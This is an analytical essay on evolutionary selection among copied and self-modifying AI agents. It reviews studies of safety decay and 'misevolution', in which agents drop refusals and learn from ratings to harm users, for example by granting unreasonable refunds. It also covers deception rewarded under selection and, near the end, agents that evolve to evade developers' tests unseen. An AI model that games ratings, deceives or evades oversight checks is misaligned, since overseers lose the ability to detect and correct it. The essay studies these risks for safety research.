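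In Absolute Zero, one model alternately writes and solves programming problems, and trains on the results. SEAgent, which operates a computer, finds where it recently failed and sets itself harder tasks in those areas. Other agents write their own tools and store them for later jobs. AFlow searches through workflows written as code and keeps those that score well.

In each of these systems, the agent supplies the tasks, data or code, but people still write the rule that turns experience into changes and choose the score those changes should improve. An agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, has more control over what varies, but people still decide how to evaluate the variants. Harris's model also starts from this division between machine-made variation and human-controlled selection.

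### A one-way tree of programs

A program that redesigns itself is very unlikely to repeat an earlier design, because the number of different programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore arranges programs on an infinite tree. Each branch leads from a program to a successor it might design, and no path returns to an earlier point. A copy made in a later generation counts as a new point.

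In the model, Q(n, m) is the probability that program m, if it produces a successor, produces program n. The fitness f(m) is, as before, the computing power that people give to program m's descendants. People might base this amount on how well the program does its other jobs, or on their own judgement after talking to it or testing its successors. A program that can never produce a successor has a fitness of zero.

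If y(m) is the amount of program m in one generation, the amount of program n in the next is

Σₘ Q(n, m) f(m) y(m).

This is the first term of the replicator-mutator equation, applied one generation at a time. To predict which programs win, Harris follows whole lineages. Start with one unit of a program and let Z(s) be the total amount of its descendants after s generations. The program's lineage exponent is

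g = lim Z(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞,

the long-run average factor by which its lineage grows per generation. It equals the geometric mean, over generations, of the lineage's average fitness. For some erratic lineages the limit does not exist, and Harris then uses upper and lower limits.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's, so a developer who compares only the current programs would choose A. But A's lineage then stops growing, while B's grows by 20% per generation. B's lineage is larger from the eighth generation on, and after 30 generations it makes up 98.5% of the combined population.

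A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage includes all of the descendant's, but it can easily be lower. In one of Harris's examples, the original program has a fitness of 1, and each program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit. The first step changes fitness by 1/2, the next by 1/4, and so on. The original's exponent is 2, but its less fit successor has a fitness of 0.5 and an exponent of only 1, because none of its descendants can exceed a fitness of 1. That successor's lineage may grow for a while, but its share of the population goes to zero, as does the share of any lineage that descends from a less fit successor at any step.

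Selection in this model favours programs that design good designers, but it does not guarantee that fitness rises. If each program can design only one successor, and each successor is half as fit as its parent, then every generation consists of one program and people have nothing better to choose. They can reduce its computing power, but that does not improve the next design. The same problem can arise with several branches if all of them get worse. In terms of the Price equation, faulty transmission can outweigh selection, and this model has no flow back to fitter designs to limit the decline.

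Harris first considers a mild safeguard, in which every program has at least a probability η of producing a successor no less fit than itself. The long-run geometric mean of average fitness is then at least ηf*, where f* is the highest fitness that the original program's lineage can reach or approach. With η = 0.1 and f* = 2, this lower bound is only 0.2, and average fitness can keep fluctuating forever.

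### Locked copies

A developer whose newest model disappoints can go back to an older one. Harris represents something similar with locked copies, which have the same fitness as the program they came from and produce only further locked copies of themselves. He proves that if every program has at least a fixed probability η of producing a locked copy, and fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to f*. Almost the entire population ends up as locked copies with fitness close to f*.

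The proof compares two groups of programs. For any fitness level a between (1 − η)f* and f*, the first group consists of all locked copies with fitness above a. It contains a line of copies that multiplies by more than a in every generation. The second group consists of all other programs and multiplies by at most a. Its members with fitness a or less can't exceed that rate. Its fitter members are all unlocked, so at least a share η of their successors are locked copies that belong to the first group. Without those successors, the fitter members multiply by at most (1 − η)f*, which is less than a. The first group therefore takes over, however close a is to f*.

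Locked copies can become the majority even when η is very small. Suppose an original program has a fitness of 2, and 99% of its successors are redesigned versions whose whole lineages have a fitness of 1. The other 1% are locked copies. They make up 1% of the first generation, 56% of the eighth and more than 99% of the fifteenth. Under Eigen's condition, a type with twice its rivals' fitness would be lost if only 1% of its copies were intact, because αQ would be 0.02, below the required 1. This limit doesn't apply to locked copies because all the copies they make are intact.

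The result requires fitness to be bounded. If fitness can grow without limit, a new unlocked program may be so fit that its successors vastly outnumber all earlier locked copies, and most of those successors may be useless. Harris gives an example where this happens repeatedly, each time returning the share of programs with zero fitness to almost 1 − η.

An agent of the kind Omohundro describes has a reason to make locked copies, since they would keep its goals. But their abilities would also stay the same. Harris's theorem does not show how an agent could make a more capable successor with the same goals.

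### What locking does not protect

The fittest locked copies take over, and they may have different values from the original, because locking, like any exact copying, does not protect a trait from fitter rivals. If locked copies of a less honest model with a 5% fitness advantage start at 0.1% of the population, they become the majority after about 142 generations, unless people keep giving the honest model enough computing power.

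Harris's finding that evolution increases both usefulness and deception when people reward their sum follows from the same theorem. The finding assumes that some reachable programs come close to the maximum of both at once, but usefulness and deception might compete for the same resources. If they do, selection would maximise only their sum. A program that scores 8 for usefulness and 3 for deception would displace an honest one that scores 10 for usefulness, so people would get programs that are less useful and more deceptive.

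Harris suggests basing fitness on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, although programs could still learn to exploit flaws in the tests.

Convergence is also about shares of the population, and a small share can still do great harm. If 0.001% of a million agents are dangerous, that is ten agents. Harris proves that expected usefulness converges along with fitness, but only if a program's average usefulness at each level of fitness is bounded and varies smoothly. The guarantee fails if one bad program can cause a catastrophe that no amount of good work offsets.

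The model's most important limitation for studying cooperation is that its programs never interact. Each program's fitness is fixed regardless of what else is running, whereas a reciprocator's fitness depends on its partners. In the ten-round donation game, locked reciprocators would displace locked defectors if they started above 5.6% of the population and would die out if they started below it, so the population would have no single highest fitness to converge to. The model also leaves out merging programs, which people already do with AI models.

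### The proof behind "The Devil Behind Moltbook"

Many self-improving agents train on text that they or other agents have written. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a social network for AI agents, argues that a society of such agents inevitably becomes less safe if it keeps improving itself without any correction from outside.

Their proof starts from an ideal distribution of outputs, π*, which gives each possible text the probability it should have under human values. They measure how unsafe a society is by how far its actual distribution of outputs diverges from π*. In each round, the agents generate N texts, may filter them by some internal rule, and then retrain so as to make the remaining texts as probable as possible. Nothing from outside enters, so the society's next state, Θ(t+1), depends on human values only through its present state,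 Θ(t). The data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, then gives

I(π*; Θ(t+1)) ≤ I(π*; Θ(t)),

where I is the amount of information that a state carries about human values.

The inequality rules out a gain in information but does not require a loss. A society would lose no information if it copied all its models exactly in each round, or if its changes could in principle be undone. Preserving information does not guarantee safety, however, because an agent that always did the opposite of what people want would carry as much information about their values as one that always complied.

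Sampling is the first of two further steps that cause the decay. If a kind of output has probability p, the chance that none of N texts contains it is (1 − p)^N. A safe response that appears on average once in 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 10,000 texts. In a training set of 100,000, the chance is about one in 22,000.

In the second step, Wang and colleagues assume that a kind of output loses at least a fixed fraction of its expected probability, apart from a small remainder, whenever neither it nor anything similar appears in the training set. If that fraction is 10%, an output that is absent for 20 rounds in a row keeps only about 12% of its original probability. The conclusion therefore depends on how far the effects of training spread, and emergent misalignment shows that they can spread widely. If training on common refusals also maintains rare ones,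 the rare ones may hardly ever decline in this way.

Sampling also removes rare unsafe outputs as readily as rare safe ones. In the simplest case, a retrained model reproduces the frequencies in its training set exactly, so the expected frequency of any output stays the same from one round to the next. Chance moves the actual frequency up or down until it reaches zero and stays there. The society loses variety this way, as a small population does in Muller's ratchet.

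An internal filter can even make an isolated society safer. Suppose 95% of outputs are safe, and the filter passes all of these but only half of the unsafe ones. After filtering, 97.4% of the training set is safe, and after a second round with the same filter, 98.7%. The filter needs no new information about human values, because a locked copy of the original model could filter using what it learned before isolation. The society would still inherit any mistakes in the original model's judgement.

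The formal result is also weaker than the paper's main claim. It describes a "typical outcome", and only for a society whose outputs are already so concentrated that some safe ones are likely to be missing from the training set. The paper does prove that an isolated society cannot recover information about human values once all its members have lost it. That gives developers a good reason to keep stored copies and outside checks, but it does not show that every closed society will decay.

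### The Qwen experiments and Moltbook itself

Wang and colleagues also tested two small societies of agents built on Qwen3-8B, an open model, over 20 rounds. In one, a questioner wrote problems for a solver, and both learned from the results through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in a memory. After each round, the researchers made 50 harmful requests, using a standard attack designed to defeat refusals, and asked 817 questions that test truthfulness.

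In the society that used reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of responses under attack rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a 1-to-5 scale, and truthfulness fell. In the society with memory, resistance to the attack declined more slowly but truthfulness fell faster.

The change is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is modest, and the agents were already giving quite harmful responses at the start. Both societies were isolated, so without a third that received outside correction, the experiment cannot show that isolation caused the decline. Reinforcement learning on problem-solving might have had the same effect even if people had been watching.

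The evidence from Moltbook consists of selected conversations. In one, agents invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced that they had joined. In another, an agent posted a plan for destroying human civilisation, and later participants added details instead of objecting. In a third, an agent posted what appeared to be a secret access key for OpenAI's services. Wang and colleagues treat the replies as collusion, although some participants warned others not to use the key and advised replacing it.

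Moltbook was probably not closed to human influence. Wang and colleagues call it "open-ended" in their abstract and "closed" in their analysis. They trace one case to a post by "a user" who urged AIs to go on strike, and do not establish whether people had prompted the agents to write the other posts. The theory also concerns models that retrain on their own output, and Wang and colleagues give no evidence that Moltbook's agents did this. The conversations show that agents can reinforce each other's bad ideas within a discussion, but not that values decay over generations. Without a count of ordinary conversations, it is also unclear how common such cases were.

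### Measured drift in self-improving agents

Shao and colleagues took agents that other researchers had designed to get better at their jobs and measured their safety before and after self-improvement. They found that safety declined with all four kinds of change, and they call this decline "misevolution".

Among agents that change their weights, every tested model from Absolute Zero and from AgentGen, which creates its own planning tasks, became less safe. When Absolute Zero's training was repeated for 200 steps, with two models tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually throughout. The self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so this resembles the effect of customers fine-tuning a model on harmless data. The Absolute Zero models had little safety training to lose, because most of them started from base models, but AgentGen started from a model that Meta had already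 trained to follow instructions safely. SEAgent lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites that it had previously avoided.

Extra safety training after self-training raised one Absolute Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its rate before self-training.

Agents whose weights stayed the same changed even more. A coding agent with a similar name, SE-Agent, ran on Qwen3-Coder-480B and summarised lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. AFlow used Qwen2.5-72B and spent 20 rounds looking for a better workflow for programming problems. Shao and colleagues then asked both for harmful code:

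| Agent | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful code before | Harmful code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SE-Agent, with new memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| AFlow, with new workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

AFlow's final workflow, which looks harmless, makes three attempts at a task and combines them in a last step that tends to favor the most detailed answer. If the attempts were independent and each had a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time. That is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured, so favoring answers over refusals could explain nearly all of the drop in refusals. If so, the workflow selected the least cautious of several attempts, and the model's values need not have changed.

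An instruction to consider safety when combining the answers raised refusals only to 13.1%. SE-Agent improved somewhat more, to 66.9%, when told to treat its memories as references rather than rules.

An agent can also learn from its memory to pursue the wrong measure of success. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and the ratings they had earned. In one, a medical agent that had received good ratings for reassuring patients suggested deep breathing to a person who had been shot. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took actions that harmed users or the business in more than 60% of cases, and in none when they had no memory. Because the researchers wrote the histories themselves, these rates do not show how often agents acquire misleading ones.

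Agents can also carry problems from one task to the next through the tools they make. When agents built on eight different models wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a security-sensitive one, the result was unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average. Some of the tools were faulty from the start, and in other cases the agents used sound tools without the necessary checks. This is mostly a failure of competence, but if agents share their tools, a fault can spread beyond the descendants of the agent that made the tool.

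In a longer simulation, a customer service agent based on Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested it with ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted one unreasonable refund request, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. A single simulation cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a steady record is weak evidence of how an agent will behave over the next ten rounds. The timing of copying also matters, because clones made with the agent's memory at round 60 would all have inherited the habit, while those made at round 50 would not.

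## Experiments on populations of language-model agents

Researchers have begun to study how cooperation changes over many generations of competing language-model agents. In most of these experiments, the agents play a social dilemma such as the donation game, where each player gains by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate. The highest earners survive, or other agents imitate them. New agents then inherit the winners' strategies, usually as text in a prompt and often with changes.

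The models' weights stay the same throughout. Agents inherit instructions or, in some experiments, the choice of model, so the results apply to forks made by changing prompts, not by fine-tuning.

### A donor game over ten generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment that several later ones build on. Twelve agents, all using the same model, each start with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, the agents form pairs, and one agent in each pair gives the other as much as it likes. The recipient gets twice that amount. Donors in one round are recipients in the next. If every donor gave everything, the agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units. If nobody gave anything, they would each finish with 10.

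No two agents meet twice, so an agent cannot repay its partner directly, and cooperation depends on reputation. Each donor sees what the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

Vallinder and Hughes ran five simulations, each lasting ten generations, with each of three language models from 2024. At the end of each generation, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and scores, with instructions to modify this advice to create their own strategies.

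Cooperation increased across generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decreased slightly in all five runs with GPT-4o, and showed no reliable trend with Gemini 1.5 Flash. In each model's best run, the share of resources that agents gave away rose by an average of 4.35% per generation with Claude and 1.23% with Gemini, and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. One first-generation Claude agent planned to open with a donation of 40%, and one tenth-generation Claude agent planned to open with 62%. Two corresponding GPT-4o agents planned to open with 20% and 6%.

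Even with Claude, cooperation failed to develop in two of the five runs. Agents in these two runs gave 44% and 47% in the first generation, compared with 50% to 54% in the successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population needs a minimum level of cooperation at the start, as the models of tit-for-tat also predict. Five runs are weak evidence for this, since the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting levels one time in ten by chance.

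In another version, donors could give up some of their own resources to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. This option helped the Claude populations, which used it in 0.06% of encounters, but harmed the Gemini populations, which used it in 14%.

### Selection or biased rewriting

Donations could rise because of biased rewriting rather than selection for generosity. Suppose that agents give away 50% on average in the first generation, and that the survivors of each generation are no more generous than the rest. Each new agent reads the survivors' strategies and writes one that gives four percentage points more. New agents make up half the population, so the average rises by two points per generation and reaches 68% in the tenth. If selection worked against generosity, leaving survivors one point less generous than average, the average would still rise by one point per generation.

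Vallinder and Hughes noticed signs of such a mutation bias. New agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read in the best Claude run, but often less generous in the best GPT-4o run. Selection probably contributed too, because it favoured more generous agents in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run. Measuring the bias by itself would require testing the new strategies against a fixed set of partners, which Vallinder and Hughes left to future work.

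The same doubt applies to longer experiments. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* describes populations of 50 GPT-4o agents that played the repeated prisoner's dilemma on various networks for 100 generations. Each agent's strategy was a prompt in English, French or Hindi, and these prompts replicated and mutated. Cooperation persisted in all three languages, but the populations with Hindi prompts drifted towards defection. GPT-4o may have rewritten Hindi prompts differently or acted on them differently, and it is impossible to tell which from the trend over generations.

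### A market with a neutral condition

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, added a condition without selection to separate the effects of selection from those of biased rewriting. Each population had 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same arithmetic question and received 100 units of currency, whether or not its answer was right. Agents started with 1,000 units and left the population when they went bankrupt.

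In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, so agents lost money unless they were right at least 80% of the time. In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a short piece of text) they wrote. An agent whose answers stayed at the average first-round length would go bankrupt in its fifth round. A new agent replaced each bankrupt one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the new agent's system prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents "with variation".

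The neutral condition kept the rewriting but had no payments or bankruptcies. Two randomly chosen agents left in each round, and the parents of their replacements were also chosen at random. Without selection, only biased rewriting or chance could produce a trend.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first round | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, last round | 94% | 10% | 67% |
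| Tokens per answer, first round | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, last round | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| New agents per run | 19 | 49 | 48 |
| Original 20 lineages still present at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition. With only ten runs, this rise was not statistically significant, but it is too large to ignore. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose by 57 points, but the difference from the neutral condition was only 27 points, so a before-and-after comparison would overstate the market's effect. The same comparison would understate the effect of the token market, where accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the neutral condition. This suggests that selection had to overcome a tendency of rewriting to improve accuracy. Both markets differed significantly from the neutral condition in final accuracy. The increase in tokens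 in the accuracy market did not differ significantly from the neutral condition, so biased rewriting might explain it.

The neutral condition probably overstates the effect of rewriting in the accuracy market, which replaced far fewer agents. If the effect is proportional to the number of new agents, which is only a rough assumption, rewriting added about 11 points in that market and selection about 46. A closer control would give each market its own neutral condition, with as many replacements in each round as the market itself had.

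Pilgrim and colleagues did not tell the agents or the rewriting model how the markets worked. The agents had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not have adapted deliberately. Accuracy collapsed in the token market because agents that wrote less did less written reasoning. The surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator". A trait that customers want but do not pay for can thus disappear if it takes resources to maintain. Honesty could be lost in the same way if customers chose agents by price and honest work took more computing time.

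The agents never interacted, so the experiment did not test cooperation. It also tested only one modification rate, because every new agent received a rewritten prompt.

### Imitation in small and large groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied larger populations in which agents do interact. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant. Every assistant inherited a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and the type of strategy its user had asked for, either "Collective", which puts the group first, or "Selfish". For each game, the models had written 512 strategies for every combination of model and strategy type and turned them into code, so the researchers could simulate thousands of generations without running the models again.

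The assistants played three games, each lasting 20 rounds. In the public goods game, contributions double and the group shares them equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows unless they take too much.

After each generation, every user compared payoffs with one other user and sometimes copied that user's model and attitude. Selection was fairly weak. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, users copied an equally successful user half the time and one who had earned 0.1 more about 52% of the time. The table shows averages after 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0% for the group's worst possible result to 100% for its best.

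| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, Selfish users took over in all three games and welfare was low. In groups of four, many users remained Collective in the public goods and shared resource games. Willis and colleagues attribute this to selection between groups. If half of all users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four contains only Collective users, and such groups earn enough to attract imitators. A group of 64 almost never consists entirely of Collective users.

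But the incentives also change with group size. A player who contributes one unit to the public good gets back 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.03 units in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing nearly doubles. The results do not show how much of the difference comes from each cause.

Each of the two traits had a 0.25% chance per generation of changing to a random alternative, so about 0.5% of users, or two to three out of 512, changed in each generation. Changes from Collective to Selfish were as likely as changes back, so cooperation declined because imitation favoured Selfish users. Willis and colleagues repeated the experiment with different strengths of selection and more games per generation, and large groups still did badly. The repeats all used the same mutation rate, so the experiment does not show how much modification cooperation can withstand.

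Mutation may even have produced the few Collective users who remained in large groups. If Collective users earned 0.04 less than Selfish ones, mutation at this rate, equally likely in either direction, would keep them at about 11% of the population, their share in the public goods game. With the same disadvantage and a tenth of the mutation rate, they would make up about 1%.

Inheritance in this model is also weaker than the mutation rate suggests. A user who copies another's model and attitude draws a random strategy from the matching set, so an unusually good strategy cannot spread, and selection can act only on the average performance of six types. The "Selfish" label is also an unreliable guide to behaviour. In the shared resource game with groups of four, 41% of users had a Selfish Gemini assistant, yet these assistants managed the resource well.

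*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that population size matters separately from the size of the groups that play together. The researchers had five models play a game in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and could contribute some of them over ten rounds. If the group contributed less than 120 in total, a catastrophe might destroy everyone's savings. The researchers then used the measured payoffs to calculate which model would spread by imitation.

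When the whole population was one group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute less than its partners. All members of a group share the same outcome, so whoever contributes least earns most. With a 90% risk of catastrophe, groups reached the target in 47% of games under this selection, compared with 76% when models were chosen at random. When groups of six came from a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributed almost exactly its fair share, because a model that ruins its own group does badly if most of its competitors are in other groups.

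Huynh and colleagues also cite work by Celiktemel and colleagues in which prompts ended up producing defection when individuals competed, but stayed prosocial when groups competed. But selfishness does not always win when individuals compete. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes 20 runs of a simulated hunter-gatherer society in which language-model agents with selfish dispositions did badly, while those that helped everyone or helped those who had helped them had the most stable success.

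### Mutation at a fixed rate, or none

Several other experiments model inheritance more explicitly. In *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, Suzuki and Arita (2024) had 30 agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each with a personality description of about ten words. They used Llama 2 to determine how an agent with that description would act after each possible history of the last two rounds. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, and each offspring had a 5% chance of inheriting a reworded description. For each rewording, they chose at random whether to instruct Llama 2 to make the description more cooperative or more selfish.

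Agents cooperated in 31% of moves on average over 15 trials of 1,000 generations, but the rate swung widely. In one trial, cooperation stayed near 5% for about 300 generations, reached 75% around generation 850, and dropped to 15% within the next 50 generations. Abstract models of cooperation produce similar cycles.

Suzuki and Arita balanced the instructions for rewriting, but the rewriting may still not affect behaviour evenly. The most selfish of their starting descriptions led to cooperation after about 10% of histories, and the most cooperative after only about 70%. A neutral condition would show whether the rewriting itself favoured selfishness or cooperation. Suzuki and Arita also used only one mutation rate.

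Another group of experiments has no mutation. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced a method in which language models write strategies for aggressive, cooperative and neutral agents. These agents compete in a Moran process, a standard model of selection in which agents reproduce one at a time. Successful agents are more likely to reproduce, and each offspring replaces a random member of the population. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the method to four newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with three styles of prompt. Each population had 12 agents, and each run ended when they were all aggressive, all cooperative or all neutral.

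When each type of agent started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggressive agents won between 2% and 27% of runs, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When each move had a 10% chance of switching to its opposite, aggressive agents won more often in all 12 combinations. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the simplest prompt, their share of wins rose from 2% to 24%. These errors change an agent's moves but not the attitude it passes on, so the result does not show how cooperation responds to errors in inheritance.

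In the earlier work, each company's model translated its own written strategies into code. A follow-up, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), tested four Chinese models and used GPT-5.4 Mini to translate all their strategies. Cooperative agents won most often in six of 12 combinations. This rose to nine in a check with a different translator, although some of the results were near-ties. The same inherited text can therefore lead to different behaviour when a different model carries it out. A customer who copies an agent's instructions exactly but moves them to a new base model may get an agent that cooperates less.

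A mutation rate is hard to define for some populations. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which agents harvest a shared resource, see how well some of their peers have done, and vote on a group rule. Simple rule-based agents copy a successful peer's settings with small random changes. The language-model agents change their behaviour in response to what they read, without copying anything.

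### The missing test of a critical rate

None of these experiments varied how often language-model agents were modified, so none could show a critical rate above which cooperation breaks down. No other published experiment appears to have varied this rate either.

| Experiment | What agents inherit | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Advice from six survivors | In every new agent |
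| Pilgrim and colleagues | One parent's system prompt | In every new agent |
| Suzuki and Arita | A personality description | In 5% of offspring |
| Willis and colleagues | Model and attitude | 0.25% per trait per generation |
| Huynh and colleagues | Choice of model | So rarely that each change spreads or disappears before the next |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Attitude | Never |

These rates range from 0% to 100%, but the experiments cannot be combined into a single curve because their games, models and selection methods all differ.

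The closest existing test concerns survival rather than cooperation. Hintze evolved 100 populations of small self-copying networks at each of four mutation rates, from 0.000003 to 0.0001, for up to 5,000 generations. The networks' ability to reproduce declined faster at higher rates, and most populations at the highest rate died out. Some networks evolved to copy their weights without mutation, which protected them from further damage but ended their adaptation. These results confirm that a high enough mutation rate can destroy artificial replicators, but they do not show at what rate agents that can still reproduce would stop cooperating.

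Existing designs are also too small for such a test. A run of the donor game creates only 54 new agents. If 1% of them were modified and the rest were exact copies, more than half of runs would contain no modified agent.

### An experiment that could find one

A suitable experiment could use the repeated donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and a 90% chance of another round after each one. Games would then last ten rounds on average, and the agents would not know which round was the last. The experiment would need several hundred agents. Each new agent would be an exact copy of its parent with probability 1 − μ. Otherwise, a language model would rewrite the instructions it inherited.

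Researchers would first have the model rewrite reciprocating and defecting strategies many times and test every result against the same fixed partners. This would give the probabilities qⱼᵢ for the replicator-mutator equation. Suppose that 20% of rewritten reciprocators become defectors and 2% of rewritten defectors become reciprocators. With the selection strength used earlier for the ten-round game, the two-strategy equation predicts that cooperation collapses when more than about 22% of agents are rewritten per generation. Reciprocators would fall from 47% of the population to 11%, and would recover only if the rate dropped below about 17%.

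Real agents have more than two strategies, so the experiment would have to test a wide range of rates. Reasonable choices would be 0%, 1%, 3%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 50% and 100%, with extra rates wherever cooperation changes sharply. At each rate, some populations should start with mostly reciprocators and others with mostly defectors. In additional runs, researchers would raise the rate in steps and then lower it again.

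Each modification rate needs its own neutral condition, with the same number of replacements but randomly chosen parents. If cooperation declines equally with and without selection, biased rewriting is the cause. Populations with a modification rate of zero show how selection affects the variation already present. Another control would rephrase the instructions without changing the strategy, to test whether wording alone affects play. Researchers should also hold turnover constant while they vary the modification rate, and vary turnover in separate runs, because faster replacement shortens games even if every copy is exact.

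The main outcome should be the share of rounds in which both players cooperate, because the total number of cooperative moves can also rise when some agents exploit others. Tests against the fixed partners would show how many agents are still reciprocators, which differs from how often they cooperate in a particular population. The agents should also answer questions about something the game does not reward, such as whether they would tell a customer about a partner's faulty work. Cooperation could survive while honesty of this kind disappeared, or the reverse.

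Evidence for a critical rate would be a sudden drop in cooperation that occurs at nearly the same rate in repeated runs and becomes sharper in larger populations. A gradual decline would not show that such a rate exists. Further evidence would be a range of rates where populations that start with reciprocators stay cooperative but those that start with defectors do not become cooperative. Runs would need to last hundreds of generations, because the equation for tit-for-tat predicts that a population just above the critical rate can look stable for almost 300 generations.

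The cost is manageable if models write strategies that researchers then run as code. Zúñiga Bolívar paid $39.90 to generate 1,800 strategies for *Not a Monolith*, or about two cents each. At that price, rewriting strategies would cost about $14,000 for one run at each of the ten rates, with 500 agents replaced in each of 500 generations. Turning the strategies into code would add to that. Researchers could check whether the coded strategies behave realistically by running a smaller version in which agents choose each move themselves.

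Fine-tuning would need a separate experiment, because it changes behaviour differently from rewriting a prompt. Researchers could fine-tune a few hundred copies of an open model on datasets that customers commonly use, measure how each copy treats fixed partners, and draw the modified agents from these copies. Many customers start from the same base model and use the same data, so some runs should make the same change to many agents at once.

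## Ways to preserve values across copies and changes

A developer who wants later copies of an agent to keep its values can make changes rarer, remove changed agents, or limit the harm that changed agents do. Checksums, locked copies, and fresh copies from a stored original make changes rarer. But customers want modified agents, and some modified copies that lose a value are more useful to their buyers than the original.

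### How much testing is enough

Suppose a developer tests every agent once per generation and removes a share d of those that have lost the original's values. The remaining agents then make copies. Unchanged agents have a fitness of 1, and a fraction μ of their copies lose the values. Changed agents multiply faster by a fraction a and never change back. Unchanged agents therefore grow by a factor of 1 − μ per generation and changed ones by (1 + a)(1 − d), so the original lasts only if

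1 − μ > (1 + a)(1 − d).

This is Eigen's condition, αQ > 1, with Q = 1 − μ and α = 1/[(1 + a)(1 − d)]. With μ = 0.05 and a = 0.1, d must exceed about 0.14. Above that level, the share of unchanged agents settles at

1 − μ / [1 − (1 + a)(1 − d)].

| Changed agents removed per generation | Long-run share unchanged |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 14% | 7% |
| 20% | 58% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | 89% |
| 80% | 94% |
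| 100% | 95% |

A test that catches half of the changed agents (d = 0.5) provides most of the benefit of a perfect test. From there, halving the modification rate helps slightly more than raising d to 0.8. Even with a perfect test, 5% of copies are changed because they were modified after the last test. If the developer instead tests new copies before anyone runs them, d = 0.5 keeps 94% unchanged and a perfect test keeps them all unchanged.

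The necessary removal rate, d, depends heavily on how useful the changed agents are. If they multiply 50% faster than the original, d must exceed 0.37. Even if modification stopped, d would have to exceed 0.09 to keep existing changed agents with a 10% advantage from taking over. False alarms also raise the necessary rate. If the test wrongly removes 5% of unchanged agents, the minimum in the main example rises from 0.14 to 0.18.

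### Agents that pass the test

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, warn that when control over AI reproduction is imperfect, selection most strongly favors traits that help AI escape that control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of their work from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this to bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics.

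In the example with d = 0.5, suppose one in 1,000 changes produces an agent that the test catches only 5% of the time, and its descendants inherit this ability to evade the test. These evasive agents grow by a factor of 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 per generation, compared with 0.95 for unchanged agents. They become the majority after about 80 generations, or about 153 if such changes are a thousand times rarer.

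The developer would see almost no sign of this in the test results. At first, 11% of agents have changed and the test catches half of them, so 5.6% of all agents fail. Once evasive agents have replaced all the others, 5% fail, which would look like a slight improvement.

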